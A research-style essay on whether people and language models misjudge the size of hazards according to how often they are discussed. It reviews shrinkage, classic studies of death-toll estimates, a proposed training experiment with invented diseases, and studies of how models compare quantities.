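Even with perfect data, a model could underestimate a neglected disease for a reason that has little to do with how a reader treats mentions. Shrinkage is the pull of an uncertain estimate towards the average of its class. It follows the equation

$$\log \hat{M} = w \log M + (1-w) \log \mu$$

where *M̂* is the estimate, *μ* is a typical value for the class and *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the estimator gives to information about the particular case.

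If a class of hazards typically kills 50,000 people a year, an estimator might give that number half the weight on a log scale. The estimator would then put a little-discussed hazard that kills 500,000 at about 158,000, which is too low by a factor of about 3.2, and one that kills 5,000 at about 15,800, which is too high by the same factor.

This can be a sensible way to estimate. Someone who vaguely remembers an extreme number has reason to suspect the memory is wrong, because extreme values are rare. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, give the example of a person asked what share of Americans are Cambodian American. The person may have met hardly any, but most groups that people ask about are much larger, so the person guesses a higher share than experience alone would suggest. The true share is about 0.07%, so the guess is too high. Adjusting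 estimates this way for many groups reduces the average error, but it raises the estimates for small groups and lowers them for large ones.

Landy and colleagues developed this account to explain why people in surveys greatly overestimate the share of the population who are immigrants or Muslims. Researchers and journalists have often blamed fear or media coverage. The media explanation is a version of the discussion hypothesis applied to people. As Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018) put it in *The psychophysics of society*, people may infer a group's size from the amount of coverage it gets.

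The 2017 paper reanalysed two large surveys. One asked 11,527 people in 14 countries about the make-up of their own country, and the other asked 38,339 people in 20 European countries what share of the population was born abroad. People overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second. The researchers then fitted a shrinkage curve, assuming that everyone started with correct information. The average answers were typically 6 percentage points from the curve and 17 from the truth in the first survey, and 5 and 9 points in the second.

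Media coverage might explain why people overestimate a minority that is often in the news, but it doesn't explain why they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones across so many topics and countries. The results for immigrants are especially hard to explain this way. Respondents in all 14 countries in the first survey overestimated the immigrant share, by a factor of eight in at least one country, but in most countries the estimate was lower than the curve predicts for a group of that size. If coverage had any effect on these estimates beyond shrinkage, it seems to have lowered them.

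Marghetis and colleagues later tested 400 Americans on 24 groups, including some that have little to do with prejudice or news coverage, such as people who live east of the Mississippi. They overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all 10 that made up more than half. Participants who knew less about politics, or were worse with numbers, shrank their estimates more toward the middle, as one would expect if uncertainty causes the shrinkage. A YouGov survey of 3,906 Americans in 2025 again found that people greatly overestimate small groups.

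This evidence is limited because the researchers fitted their curve's two constants to the same answers the curve then explained. Some improvement was therefore guaranteed, although two constants give little freedom to fit 98 averages. More importantly, the curve has no term for volume of discussion. Its good fit shows that most of the error can arise without any effect of discussion, but Landy and colleagues allow that media bias may explain some of the rest.

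Experiments also provide direct evidence that shrinkage is not the whole explanation. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) cite their own experiments in response to *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025), a more recent statement of the shrinkage account. People saw a set of faces and estimated how many belonged to each group. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. If people expect minorities to make up less than half of a population, shrinkage towards that expectation can't produce an estimate above 50%. People also overestimated the share of Black faces more than that of White faces when each made up 25% of a set.

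Kardosh and Sklar think that minority faces attract attention and stay in memory, and that both effects probably contribute to the overestimation. Their result is a problem for a pure shrinkage account, but it supports the discussion hypothesis only indirectly, because participants overestimated faces that stood out rather than faces that appeared more often. The result resembles the older experiment with lists of famous names more than it resembles counting mentions.

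### Telling shrinkage from the effect of discussion

The shrinkage studies concern shares of a population, which Landy and colleagues express as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share to the remainder. Applying the idea to death tolls is a natural extension of their work, because log-odds and ordinary logarithms are almost the same for very small shares. For example, 500,000 deaths among 8 billion people is a share of about 0.006%.

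A language model's estimates could also shrink toward a typical number when the model can't retrieve a disease's toll. That number might be typical only of the diseases people write about most.

In the regression, pure shrinkage produces a *b* below 1, an *a* above 0 and a *c* of 0, so a low *b* is not evidence that a model responds to mentions. The two explanations also predict different errors for neglected hazards. If a lack of discussion lowers estimates, it should lower them for both large and small hazards, whereas shrinkage lowers estimates for large hazards and raises them for small ones.

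The table below compares the discussion and shrinkage predictions for four hazards. In the discussion column, *b* is 1, *c* is 0.5, and the model is correct about a hazard with a typical number of mentions. "Few" means a tenth of that number and "many" means ten times that number. In the shrinkage column, the class average is 50,000. The model gives 50% of the weight to its own information about hazards with few mentions and 90% for hazards with many, because it has more information about the latter.

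| Deaths a year | Mentions | Estimate under shrinkage | Estimate under the discussion hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Few | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| 5,000 | Few | 15,800 | 1,580 |
| 500,000 | Many | 397,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 5,000 | Many | 6,300 | 15,800 |

The two explanations predict the same estimate for a large hazard with few mentions. A model that underestimates a deadly but rarely discussed disease therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation, even though such a disease is the most natural example to cite for the discussion hypothesis. A small hazard with few mentions is more useful, because one predicted estimate is ten times the other and they fall on opposite sides of the true value.

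Under the discussion hypothesis, more mentions always raise an estimate. Under shrinkage, they bring it closer to the truth, which means raising it for a large hazard and lowering it for a small one. If a model only shrinks its estimates, a researcher would find a *c* of about 0.2 by studying only large hazards and about −0.2 by studying only small ones. The study therefore needs both, and the regression needs an extra term that lets the effect of mentions differ between large and small hazards.

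"Large" and "small" here are relative to the class average, and nobody knows in advance which average a model shrinks its estimates towards. If the average were 1,000 deaths instead of 50,000, half weight would put the neglected hazards at about 22,400 and 2,240. Both estimates would be too low, which is also what the discussion hypothesis predicts. A test should therefore include hazards that kill very few people, well below any plausible average.

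### An experiment that could settle it

Observational data can't fully separate *M* from *F*, because something in the world caused some problems to be discussed more than others. A researcher who controls the training text can vary the two independently. Gaber et al. and O'Neill et al. trained models on invented facts, and the same method would work with invented diseases.

Suppose a researcher makes up 160 diseases and assigns each at random to one of four death tolls, from 500 to 500,000, and one of four levels of discussion, from 100 to 100,000 mentions, with ten diseases in each of the 16 combinations. The assignment is random because some invented names will sound deadlier than others. Each disease gets the same number of passages that state its toll, say 50, in varied wording so that the model has a good chance of learning to use the number. All the other mentions give no clue about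 the toll, so they can report that a doctor gave a lecture on the disease but can't call it a catastrophe.

The researcher measures *c* by checking how much estimates rise with mentions among diseases with the same toll, and *b* by checking how much they rise with the stated toll among diseases with the same number of mentions. Measuring *b* is necessary because estimates that don't change with mentions could mean either that the model used the stated tolls or that it learned nothing about any of the diseases. Measuring both also shows whether *c* is larger than *b*, as the strong version requires.

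The researcher wrote the figures and counted the mentions, so *M* and *F* contain no measurement error, and random assignment removes the correlation between them. The predictions are then easy to tell apart. If the model relies on the figures, diseases with the same toll will get the same estimate however often they are mentioned. If the discussion hypothesis is right, estimates will rise with mentions at every toll. If extra mentions only change how certain the model is, estimates for large and small tolls will move closer together or further apart.

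Several details would affect how much we could learn from the result:

- A second set of diseases should get extra mentions that do repeat the toll. These mentions help the model remember the number, so a comparison with the first set would separate the effect of memory from the effect of bare mentions.

- A third set should have mentions but no stated toll. If estimates rise with mentions only in this set, the model uses discussion as a clue when it has nothing better. That might be quite reasonable. It would be more worrying if mentions still affected the answer for diseases whose toll the model can recite.

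- The researcher should ask for the number of deaths, ask which of two diseases kills more people, and ask which deserves more research money. The three answers could differ.

- The invented diseases should go into an ordinary corpus, mixed evenly with text about real ones. In a corpus of invented diseases alone, mentions would have no connection with size, and a model might learn to ignore them. A model trained on real text has no such lesson to learn, so the artificial corpus could hide an effect that exists in practice.

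Even a well-designed experiment would probably use a fairly small model, because training a large one from scratch is expensive. A small model retains fewer figures and might rely more on how often a problem is mentioned, so a positive result might not apply to the largest models. A cheaper option is to ask existing models about real problems that are similar in size but get very different amounts of discussion. But nobody assigned those amounts at random, so some other difference between the problems could explain the result.

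### Tests that plant an example in the prompt

Existing tests of language models for an "availability heuristic" could be mistaken for evidence about the discussion hypothesis. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias, all set in business situations. In the availability test, the prompt describes an event and asks for the probability of an outcome, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. A second version of the prompt adds a recent example of that outcome. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a rise from 40% to 50% scores 0.2.

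GPT-4o averaged 0.13, lower than its 0.65 for information bias, the habit of asking for information that could not change a decision. But any score on this test, high or low, would be weak evidence about the effect of 100,000 mentions in a training corpus, because the test adds one example to the prompt and does not change the training data. It also asks for the probability of a future outcome, and the prompt contains no established figure that the model should have used instead.

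A positive score is not clearly a mistake either. Suppose a manager has seen a supplier deliver late on two of ten orders and puts the chance of another late delivery at 20%. If the next order is also late, the record becomes three in eleven, or 27%, and the nearest option on the scale is 30%. The manager's score would be 0.33, well above GPT-4o's, even though the manager had only made ordinary use of new evidence. The latest late delivery would be irrelevant to the estimate only if the manager had already counted it.

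*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for several families of bias. It gives each model two versions of a question, one with a trigger and one without, and defines the bias as the difference between the answers. The "information processing and salience" family includes the kind of error that Tversky and Kahneman described, but *CogBias* represents this family with a task that measures whether a model's preference depends on which option comes first. The preference depended on order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for a Llama model and 66% for a Qwen model. These effects are large, but the order of options in a prompt is unrelated to how often a corpus mentions them.

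Comparing paired prompts isolates the effect of a trigger well because everything else about the model stays the same. That includes the training data, which makes the comparison a poor test of the discussion hypothesis. Suppose a model has learned from B's 100,000 mentions to overestimate B's deaths tenfold. It would give the same inflated answer with and without the trigger, so its bias score would be zero.

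## What people's estimates of causes of death show

Psychologists have been testing a version of the discussion hypothesis on people since the 1970s, using causes of death. Official statistics show how many people die of each cause, and newspapers report some causes far more than others. The first large study concluded that people's errors partly followed newspaper coverage. Textbooks still repeat that conclusion, but later data support it much less.

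### Estimates of 41 causes

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) listed 41 causes of death. Apart from smallpox, the rarest was vitamin poisoning, which killed about one American a year. The most common was disease of any kind, which killed about 1.7 million.

In the most relevant experiment, 74 people who answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon student newspaper estimated how many Americans each cause killed in a year. As a starting point, the researchers correctly told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They then dropped four people with extreme answers and averaged the remaining answers on a log scale.

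The logarithms of the average estimates and of the true tolls had a correlation of about 0.9. The estimates were less accurate than this correlation suggests. The deadliest cause killed more than a million times as many people as the rarest, so anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than botulism will do well by this measure. The same participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed 15 times as many.

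Lichtenstein and colleagues found two biases. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, the pattern shrinkage produces. Estimates changed from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the group given the vehicle figure and at about 250 in the group given the electrocution figure. The supplied number also shifted the answers overall, since the group given the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

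The second bias was that people overestimated or underestimated particular causes compared with others that had similar death tolls. The researchers identified these causes by fitting a curve to the estimates and looking at which ones lay above or below it. Tornadoes, floods, homicide and motor accidents were well above the curve in both groups, while diabetes, asthma and heart disease were well below it. The two groups' deviations from the curve had a correlation of 0.91, so the errors were shared rather than random. The discussion hypothesis is about this second bias, because it is what remains after accounting for true magnitude.

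Better-informed people made the same mistakes. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more people. The students were right 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Stroke killed almost twice as many people as all accidents together, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

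The researchers also asked other students to compare how often the two words in a pair appear in ordinary writing, and these students were much more accurate. Their judged ratios had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ratios, against 0.69 for the students who compared causes of death. So people can register how often they meet a word without trying to count, much as the Olmo models did in the popularity test.

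### Comparing the estimates with a newspaper

To see whether coverage could explain the second bias, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of a local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, from 1975. They counted the deaths it reported from each cause and measured the space it gave them. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. Homicide was somewhat rarer than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space.

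Combs and Slovic, from the same team, published a fuller study of newspaper coverage in 1979. They concluded that newspapers greatly underreported all forms of disease and overreported violent and often catastrophic events (quoted in Pachur, 2024, *The perception of dramatic risks*).

This table gives some of the 1978 results. The first column of estimates comes from the group given the vehicle figure, and the second from the group given the electrocution figure.

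| Cause | Deaths a year | Estimate (vehicle group) | Estimate (electrocution group) | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 1 |
| Pregnancy, childbirth and abortion | 451 | 1,932 | 935 | 0 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 2,918 | 94 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 1,425 | 47 |
| Leukaemia | 14,555 | 2,807 | 2,220 | 1 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 2,768 | 15 |
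| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 3,280 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0 |

Fire and drowning killed the same number of people, but the newspaper reported twice as many deaths from fire, and both groups' estimates for fire were about twice as high. If coverage caused the difference, *c*, the exponent on mentions in the equation for the discussion hypothesis, would be about 1. On the same assumption, comparing tornadoes with lightning gives a *c* between 0.5 and 0.6. But accidental falls got 15 times as much coverage as leukaemia, and that pair gives a *c* of about zero in one group and slightly below zero in the other, so someone could support almost any view by choosing pairs from this table.

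Across all the causes, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated with the second bias at 0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other, more strongly than any other single measure the researchers tried. This supports the discussion hypothesis, although the evidence comes from 40 causes and half a year of one newspaper.

Newspaper coverage also leaves much unexplained. The newspaper reported no deaths from pregnancy, childbirth or abortion, yet people overestimated these deaths about as much as any other cause on the list except accidents. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that young people may know more about deaths in pregnancy and on the roads than about deaths from stroke or diabetes. If so, the students were generalising from the people around them and not from the news.

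In two final experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They told 30 students that publicity and memorable details lead people to overestimate some causes, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. These students did no better than 22 who got no warning. The researchers then showed other students the wrong answers from the first experiment and asked them to improve on those answers. On average, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth when students were given an explanation of the likely sources of error, compared with 52.4% when they were not.

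People may be unable to correct for the effect of publicity even when they know about it. Another possibility is that publicity did not cause most of the errors, so the warning gave people little to correct.

### Four ways to judge which risk is larger

Lichtenstein and colleagues offered the availability heuristic as an explanation, but they did not specify what comes to mind or how people turn it into an estimate. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser turned the idea into two precise mechanisms and tested them against two others.

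The first mechanism is recall of instances. Someone judging whether heart attacks or breast cancer kill more people thinks of relatives, friends and acquaintances who died of each, and chooses the cause that killed more of them. To predict these choices, the researchers asked a separate group how many such deaths they could remember.

The second is fluency, or how easily a person processes the name of a risk after meeting it many times. The researchers measured it by counting how often phrases such as "died from breast cancer" appeared in a German archive of more than a billion words. This is close to the extreme version of the discussion hypothesis, in which only mentions matter.

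The third is regressed frequency, in which people keep a roughly accurate record of how often each risk occurs, but random errors in memory pull their judgments towards the average. The researchers set this pull at 10%, based on an earlier study of students' estimates.

Under the fourth mechanism, people know only the typical number of deaths from a cause in each category. In Germany, the average was 4,835 deaths a year for a disease, 860 for a type of accident and 25 for a natural hazard. Someone who knows only that ovarian cancer is a disease and lightning is a natural hazard could still correctly guess that the cancer kills more people.

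Each mechanism gives a number *x* for each risk, such as the deaths that people remember or the mentions in the archive. The predicted share of people who choose risk *a* over risk *b* is

$$P(a) = \frac{x_a}{x_a + x_b}$$

For example, if people can recall 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, the recall mechanism predicts that 75% will choose heart attacks.

The participants in both studies were students in Berlin. In the first study, 110 students judged either the American list of causes of death, pairs drawn from ten cancers, or pairs drawn from ten infectious diseases. For cancers and infections, students chose which disease in each pair had more new cases a year. In the second study, 80 students judged every possible pair from 24 cancers or 24 infections.

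| Set of risks | Typical ratio between the two risks | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of death | 10.9 | 71.2% |
| Cancers, first study | 3.5 | 68.2% |
| Infections, first study | 72.4 | 80.6% |
| Cancers, second study | 3.2 | 62.8% |
| Infections, second study | 37.4 | 62.1% |

People did best when the two risks differed most, but the last row shows that the size of the difference only partly explains how well they did. Paying them for accuracy had no effect.

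Averaged across the sets, predictions from recall were off by 19.8 percentage points, those from regressed frequency by 20.5, from fluency by 26.6, and from category averages by 29.2. Fluency still predicted poorly when measured by how quickly each person recognised a disease's name.

Cancers were the one clear exception. Newspaper mentions predicted the ranking of choices for cancers better than any other mechanism, with a correlation of 0.80 in the first study, compared with −0.25 for infections. The German students may therefore have relied on the amount of discussion for some subjects. But mentions also partly reflect how common each cancer is, so some of the 0.80 correlation could arise even if no student used them.

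### Why recall and regressed frequency were hard to separate

The two best mechanisms did equally well. This may seem odd, because one assumes that people have a roughly correct record of frequencies, while the other is a form of the heuristic that psychologists usually use to explain mistakes.

The two mechanisms, recalling deaths among acquaintances and knowing the true tolls approximately, made similar predictions for many pairs of causes because a person's acquaintances are a fairly good sample. For the list of causes of death, the number of deaths people remembered had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true tolls.

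Where their predictions differed, the two mechanisms failed in different ways, and the failures roughly cancelled out. Regressed frequency can never predict that most people will choose the wrong risk, because pulling two numbers towards their average does not change which is larger. But most people chose wrongly in 199 of the 736 pairs. Recall correctly predicted 162 of those mistakes, but it also predicted that most people would choose wrongly in 74 pairs where most were right.

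The mechanism that best explained people's judgments also depended on the type of disease. In the second study, Hertwig and colleagues compared the mechanisms person by person, using pairs for which the predictions differed. Recall best explained the judgments of 22 of the 31 people they could classify for cancers, while regressed frequency did so for 17 of 26 for infections. Recall gave a definite answer for only 24% of all pairs, since many people know nobody who has had typhoid or malaria. The researchers suggest that people switch strategy when they have no cases to recall.

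Their third study casts doubt on the first of the 1978 biases. When students estimated the number of deaths or cases directly, they again seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones when researchers grouped the causes by true toll. Grouping the same data by estimate gives the opposite pattern, in which the highest estimates are too high and the lowest are too low. Random error produces both patterns, just as very tall parents tend to have shorter children and very tall children tend to have shorter parents. The overestimation of rare causes therefore needn't reflect any systematic bias in how people think.

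Other evidence for the availability heuristic had also weakened by then. Tversky and Kahneman had argued that people misjudge how often a letter such as R appears first or third in a word because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this in 1998 and found little evidence that recall was distorted in this way, according to a footnote in the study by Hertwig and colleagues.

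### Pachur's reanalysis

Hertwig and colleagues tested how people choose between risks, but did not directly test whether dramatic causes mislead people. Lichtenstein and colleagues had looked at which causes were furthest from the curve and observed that the overestimated ones were sensational, but they had not tested this statistically. Pachur, who had worked on the German study, went back to the original data and looked for other studies that had used the same causes.

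He screened 816 articles that cited the 1978 paper and asked other researchers for unpublished data. Apart from the original, only two datasets had both estimates of deaths and a measure of media coverage for at least half of the causes. One was the German dataset, with 45 people. The other came from a 2012 study by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, in which 85 people in Switzerland estimated the number of deaths from each cause and reported how many cases they could remember from the media and from their own social circle.

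Pachur sorted 39 of the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, using descriptions in the papers from the 1970s. This sorting is slightly circular for the American data, because some of those descriptions are lists of causes that people had overestimated or underestimated. Diabetes, for example, counts as undramatic because it appears in a sentence about underestimated causes. He therefore also had 250 Americans rate how dramatic they found each of the 41 causes, which avoids the problem.

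He then ranked the causes in each dataset by true toll, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and scaled each ranking from 0 to 1. The distortion in coverage is a cause's media rank minus its true rank, and the distortion in people's estimates is its estimated rank minus its true rank. If the news makes people overestimate dramatic causes, both distortions should be higher for those causes.

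To test this, Pachur used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data, in this case one in which drama affects the distortion and one in which it doesn't. A factor of 6 means that the data are six times as probable under the first model, and a factor of one sixth means the reverse. Pachur treats anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive. These are the results with the drama ratings:

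| Data | Bayes factor for distorted coverage | Bayes factor for distorted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 19,907 | 0.07 |
| All three | 210,914 | 0.20 |

The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in the United States, Germany and Switzerland. The original American data gave moderate evidence that people overestimated these causes, but the evidence from the German and Swiss data favoured no effect.

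In a ranking of 41 causes, dramatic causes were about ten places too high in media coverage, relative to true death tolls and compared with undramatic causes. In people's estimates, they were only about one place too high, with an uncertainty range from about one place too low to four places too high.

Pachur also ran an analysis closer to the regression for the discussion hypothesis. He predicted people's rankings from media coverage and from deaths in their social circles, while controlling for the true ranking. The Bayes factor for social circles was 120, which is very strong evidence that these deaths predict the rankings. For media coverage it was 0.17, which Pachur calls strong evidence against a link, though it is only moderate on the scale he sets out. In the American data alone, media coverage did predict the estimates.

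### How much the reanalysis settles

The case against any effect of drama is weaker when more data are included. Pachur found eight more datasets with estimates of deaths but no measure of coverage. Most showed no sign of an effect, but when he combined all 11 datasets, the Bayes factors were 0.40 with the two categories and 0.67 with the ratings, both inconclusive. The estimated effect of the ratings was small but positive, and its margin of error excluded zero. The Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), a press release about the study, reports that the additional studies confirmed the conclusion, but a small effect of drama would fit them at least as well.

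Ranks can also miss distortions. If news coverage doubled people's estimate of tornado deaths without moving tornadoes past the next cause on the list, the ranking would not change. Pachur acknowledges this, but points out that ranks did reveal a distortion in the 1978 estimates and in all three sets of media data.

The measures of coverage may be a bigger problem. Phrases in a newspaper archive or people's memories of the media only roughly indicate what participants had read and watched, so measurement error could make the link between coverage and estimates look weaker than it is. This can't easily explain the whole result, because the same measures were good enough to show a large distortion in the media.

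The results therefore count heavily against the strong version of the discussion hypothesis for people, in which coverage influences estimates more than true magnitude does, but they are compatible with the weak version. They also show that people can rank dramatic causes of death about as accurately as other causes, even when news coverage greatly overrepresents the dramatic ones.

Pachur's explanation is that people pay attention to where an example came from. They may remember many murders from the news but discount them, and give more weight to the deaths of people they knew. This would be sensible, because in all three datasets deaths in people's social circles were a better guide to the true ranking than media coverage. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that warning people about publicity didn't improve their answers, unless they were already discounting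 the news as much as they could.

The conclusion covers estimates of how many people die, not how worried people feel or what they think a government should do. Pachur notes that coverage may affect those judgments differently and the evidence is mixed. In the press release, he says the media can still influence how people perceive risks.

### What does not carry over to a language model

Hertwig and colleagues contrast a person's social circle with a "virtual circle", the deaths and diseases that the person encounters only through mass media. They argue that people who relied on the virtual circle would make more distorted estimates. If people avoid the distortions of the news by thinking about people they know, a language model can't do the same, because it has no relatives or acquaintances and learns only from text.

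In the German archive, the rank correlation between mentions and true frequencies was 0.74 for the varied list of causes of death, 0.44 for cancers and 0.23 for infections. A model that judged frequency only by mentions in a similar body of text would therefore seem fairly accurate on the varied list, but much less so when comparing one infection with another.

Training text also contains obituaries, memoirs and posts about illness in the family, but these are probably not as good a sample of deaths as a real social circle. People tend to hear about most deaths in their own family, whatever the cause, whereas they choose which deaths to write about. A model might still, in principle, learn more from these accounts than from crime reports.

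The other large difference, which favours the model, is that its training text includes mortality tables and many articles that quote them. The participants in Oregon had one official figure and had to estimate the other 40 from memory and general knowledge. The experiments on people therefore mostly show how people estimate a toll they don't know. They are closest to the part of the proposed training experiment in which the text mentions invented diseases without stating their tolls, and they provide little evidence about an estimator that has learned the figures.

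The original list is also a poor test for a model, because psychologists have discussed the 1978 study for decades, often with the same examples of tornadoes, homicide and diabetes. A model that correctly ranks diabetes above homicide as a cause of death might have learned this from a mortality table, or from one of the many texts that use the pair to show how people misjudge risks.

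## What experiments on language models show

A model that can state the lengths of two rivers has the numbers it needs to work out which is longer. The third premise of the objection from stated figures is that models do make this comparison when they have the numbers.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models how large various things are, asked separately which of two things is larger, and checked whether the answers agreed.

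### Asking for the numbers and the comparison

The questions covered ten attributes: river length, mountain height, building height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, people's social media follower counts, the atomic number of elements and the heat of chilli peppers. For most attributes, the researchers chose about 1,000 items, starting with those whose Wikipedia pages get the most views. They asked a model about each pair of items in twelve ways, using three wordings for which item is larger and three for which is smaller, each with the items in both orders.

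They tested ten openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and scored each one in three ways. Numerical accuracy is how often the model's own numbers put a pair in the right order. Pairwise accuracy is how often the model chooses correctly when someone asks it to compare the pair. Internal consistency is how often its choice agrees with its own numbers. This is how the scores would work for a question about whether the Danube or the Rhine is longer (the Danube is):

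| Model's numbers | Model's choice | Numbers in right order? | Choice right? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 2,850 km, Rhine 1,230 km | Danube | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danube 2,850 km, Rhine 1,230 km | Rhine | Yes | No | No |
| Danube 1,000 km, Rhine 1,200 km | Rhine | No | No | Yes |

Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy. That can happen only if models often make the mistake in the second row, where they have usable numbers but give an answer that contradicts them. The smallest models were barely better than chance at comparing. Larger models were better, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing.

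Some of this gap comes from the scoring. If a model's answer contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth, because models sometimes mentioned a year as well as a population. They also asked for each number in three ways and used the answer the model was most confident in, but they counted all twelve versions of each comparison. A model that always picks the first item will get half of those versions wrong, even if its numbers are accurate. These choices favour the numerical answers over the comparisons, so the true gap is probably smaller than reported, though the low consistency of the smaller models is hard to explain by scoring alone.

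### Popularity against the model's own numbers

If models don't always follow their numbers, they might follow how well known each item is. Lehmann and colleagues looked at this cue, the order of the items in the question, and word association, which is whether an item's name tends to appear in contexts more like those of words such as "longest" or those of words such as "shortest". Word association can mislead, since it ranks Palermo, with about 674,000 people, above Islamabad, with about 1.9 million.

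Popularity is difficult to study because the more popular item is often the right answer. The more popular country was also the more populous one in 68% of pairs, and the more popular river was the longer one in 61%. The more popular element was the heavier one in only 24% of pairs, because the best-known elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light.

To deal with this, the researchers selected a balanced subset of the questions. For each question, they noted whether the larger item was the more popular one, whether it came first, whether word association pointed to it, and whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order. They took the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations, so every cue is right half the time, and whether one cue is right doesn't help predict whether another is. This meant discarding many questions. For Qwen3-32B, they kept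 3,872 of 18,322 questions about rivers and only 90 of 4,704 about countries.

They measured the effect of each cue with a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the cue points to the right answer}}{\text{accuracy when the cue points to the wrong answer}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
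| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Order in the question | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, the largest of the three surface cues in every model |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models |

Suppose a large model gets 60% of the balanced subset right. A risk ratio of 1.5 for its own numbers means it is right 72% of the time when those numbers rank the pair correctly and 48% when they don't. With a risk ratio of 1.1 for popularity, the two percentages are 63% and 57%, and with 1.25 they are 67% and 53%. Popularity changes the model's accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points, and its own numbers change it by 24.

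This is the best evidence so far for the weak version of the discussion hypothesis in models, at least for comparisons. It also counts against the strong version in the largest models, where the numbers have more effect than popularity. The risk ratios can't be converted directly into *b* and *c*, the exponents on true magnitude and on mentions, because they are based only on which item is more popular, not by how much.

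Even the weak version is uncertain. Lehmann and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away each effect. For popularity and word association, it would need a risk ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.6 with both the cue and the model's accuracy. One candidate is the size of the difference between the two items, which the balanced subset doesn't control for. Where popular items tend to be larger, pairs in which the more popular item is larger will tend to have bigger differences, which are easier to judge.

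### When a model follows its numbers

The researchers also tried to predict each model's choices from popularity, word association and order alone. For the smallest models, these surface cues predicted the choices better than the model's own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers were better predictors, although the cues still predicted about 65% of choices for the two 32-billion-parameter models. The comparison slightly favored the cues, because the researchers fitted the cue-based predictions to each model's choices, separately for every attribute and wording, but did no such fitting for the numbers.

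When a model's numbers and the surface cues implied different answers, models of all sizes were more likely to follow their numbers if the two numbers were far apart, but this tendency was stronger in larger models. In the smallest models, the average gap between the numbers was only 0.04 standard deviations wider on questions where the model followed its numbers than on those where it followed the cues. In 32-billion-parameter models, it was 0.79 standard deviations wider. The larger models also tended to fall back on surface cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

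This looks like a sensible policy, much like shrinkage, and it would explain why the larger models compared better than some smaller models with equally good numbers. But a model's choices can agree with its numbers even if it didn't use them. A model that used only the rough information that the Nile is very long would also choose in line with its numbers whenever the two lengths are far apart. To settle this, researchers would have to change a number stored in the model and see whether its comparisons change too, which Lehmann and colleagues suggest as future work.

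A simpler check was to swap the order of the items on questions where the numbers and the surface cues had both predicted the model's choice. Many smaller and mid-sized models then changed their answer, so the order had determined it. The larger models kept about 30% of these answers, even though the surface cues now predicted the other item.

### Written reasoning

All of these results come from models that answered immediately. Lehmann and colleagues retested the three Qwen3 models, which can also reason in writing before answering, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced subset, the effects of popularity, order and word association became negligible in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but the effect of popularity stayed about the same in the 1.7-billion-parameter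 model.

If this holds for other models, it strengthens the objection, because many current systems reason before they answer. But reasoning didn't make the models fully consistent. In the sample of reasoning that the researchers read, a model often seemed to settle on an answer before retrieving any numbers, and then gave numbers that supported that answer. Sometimes those numbers differed from the ones it gave when asked directly.

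Relying on its own numerical estimates also helps a model only if those estimates are accurate. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to say which of two mountains is lower. It had estimated Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686 metres. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so comparing its estimates would have given the wrong answer.

### Page views are not mentions

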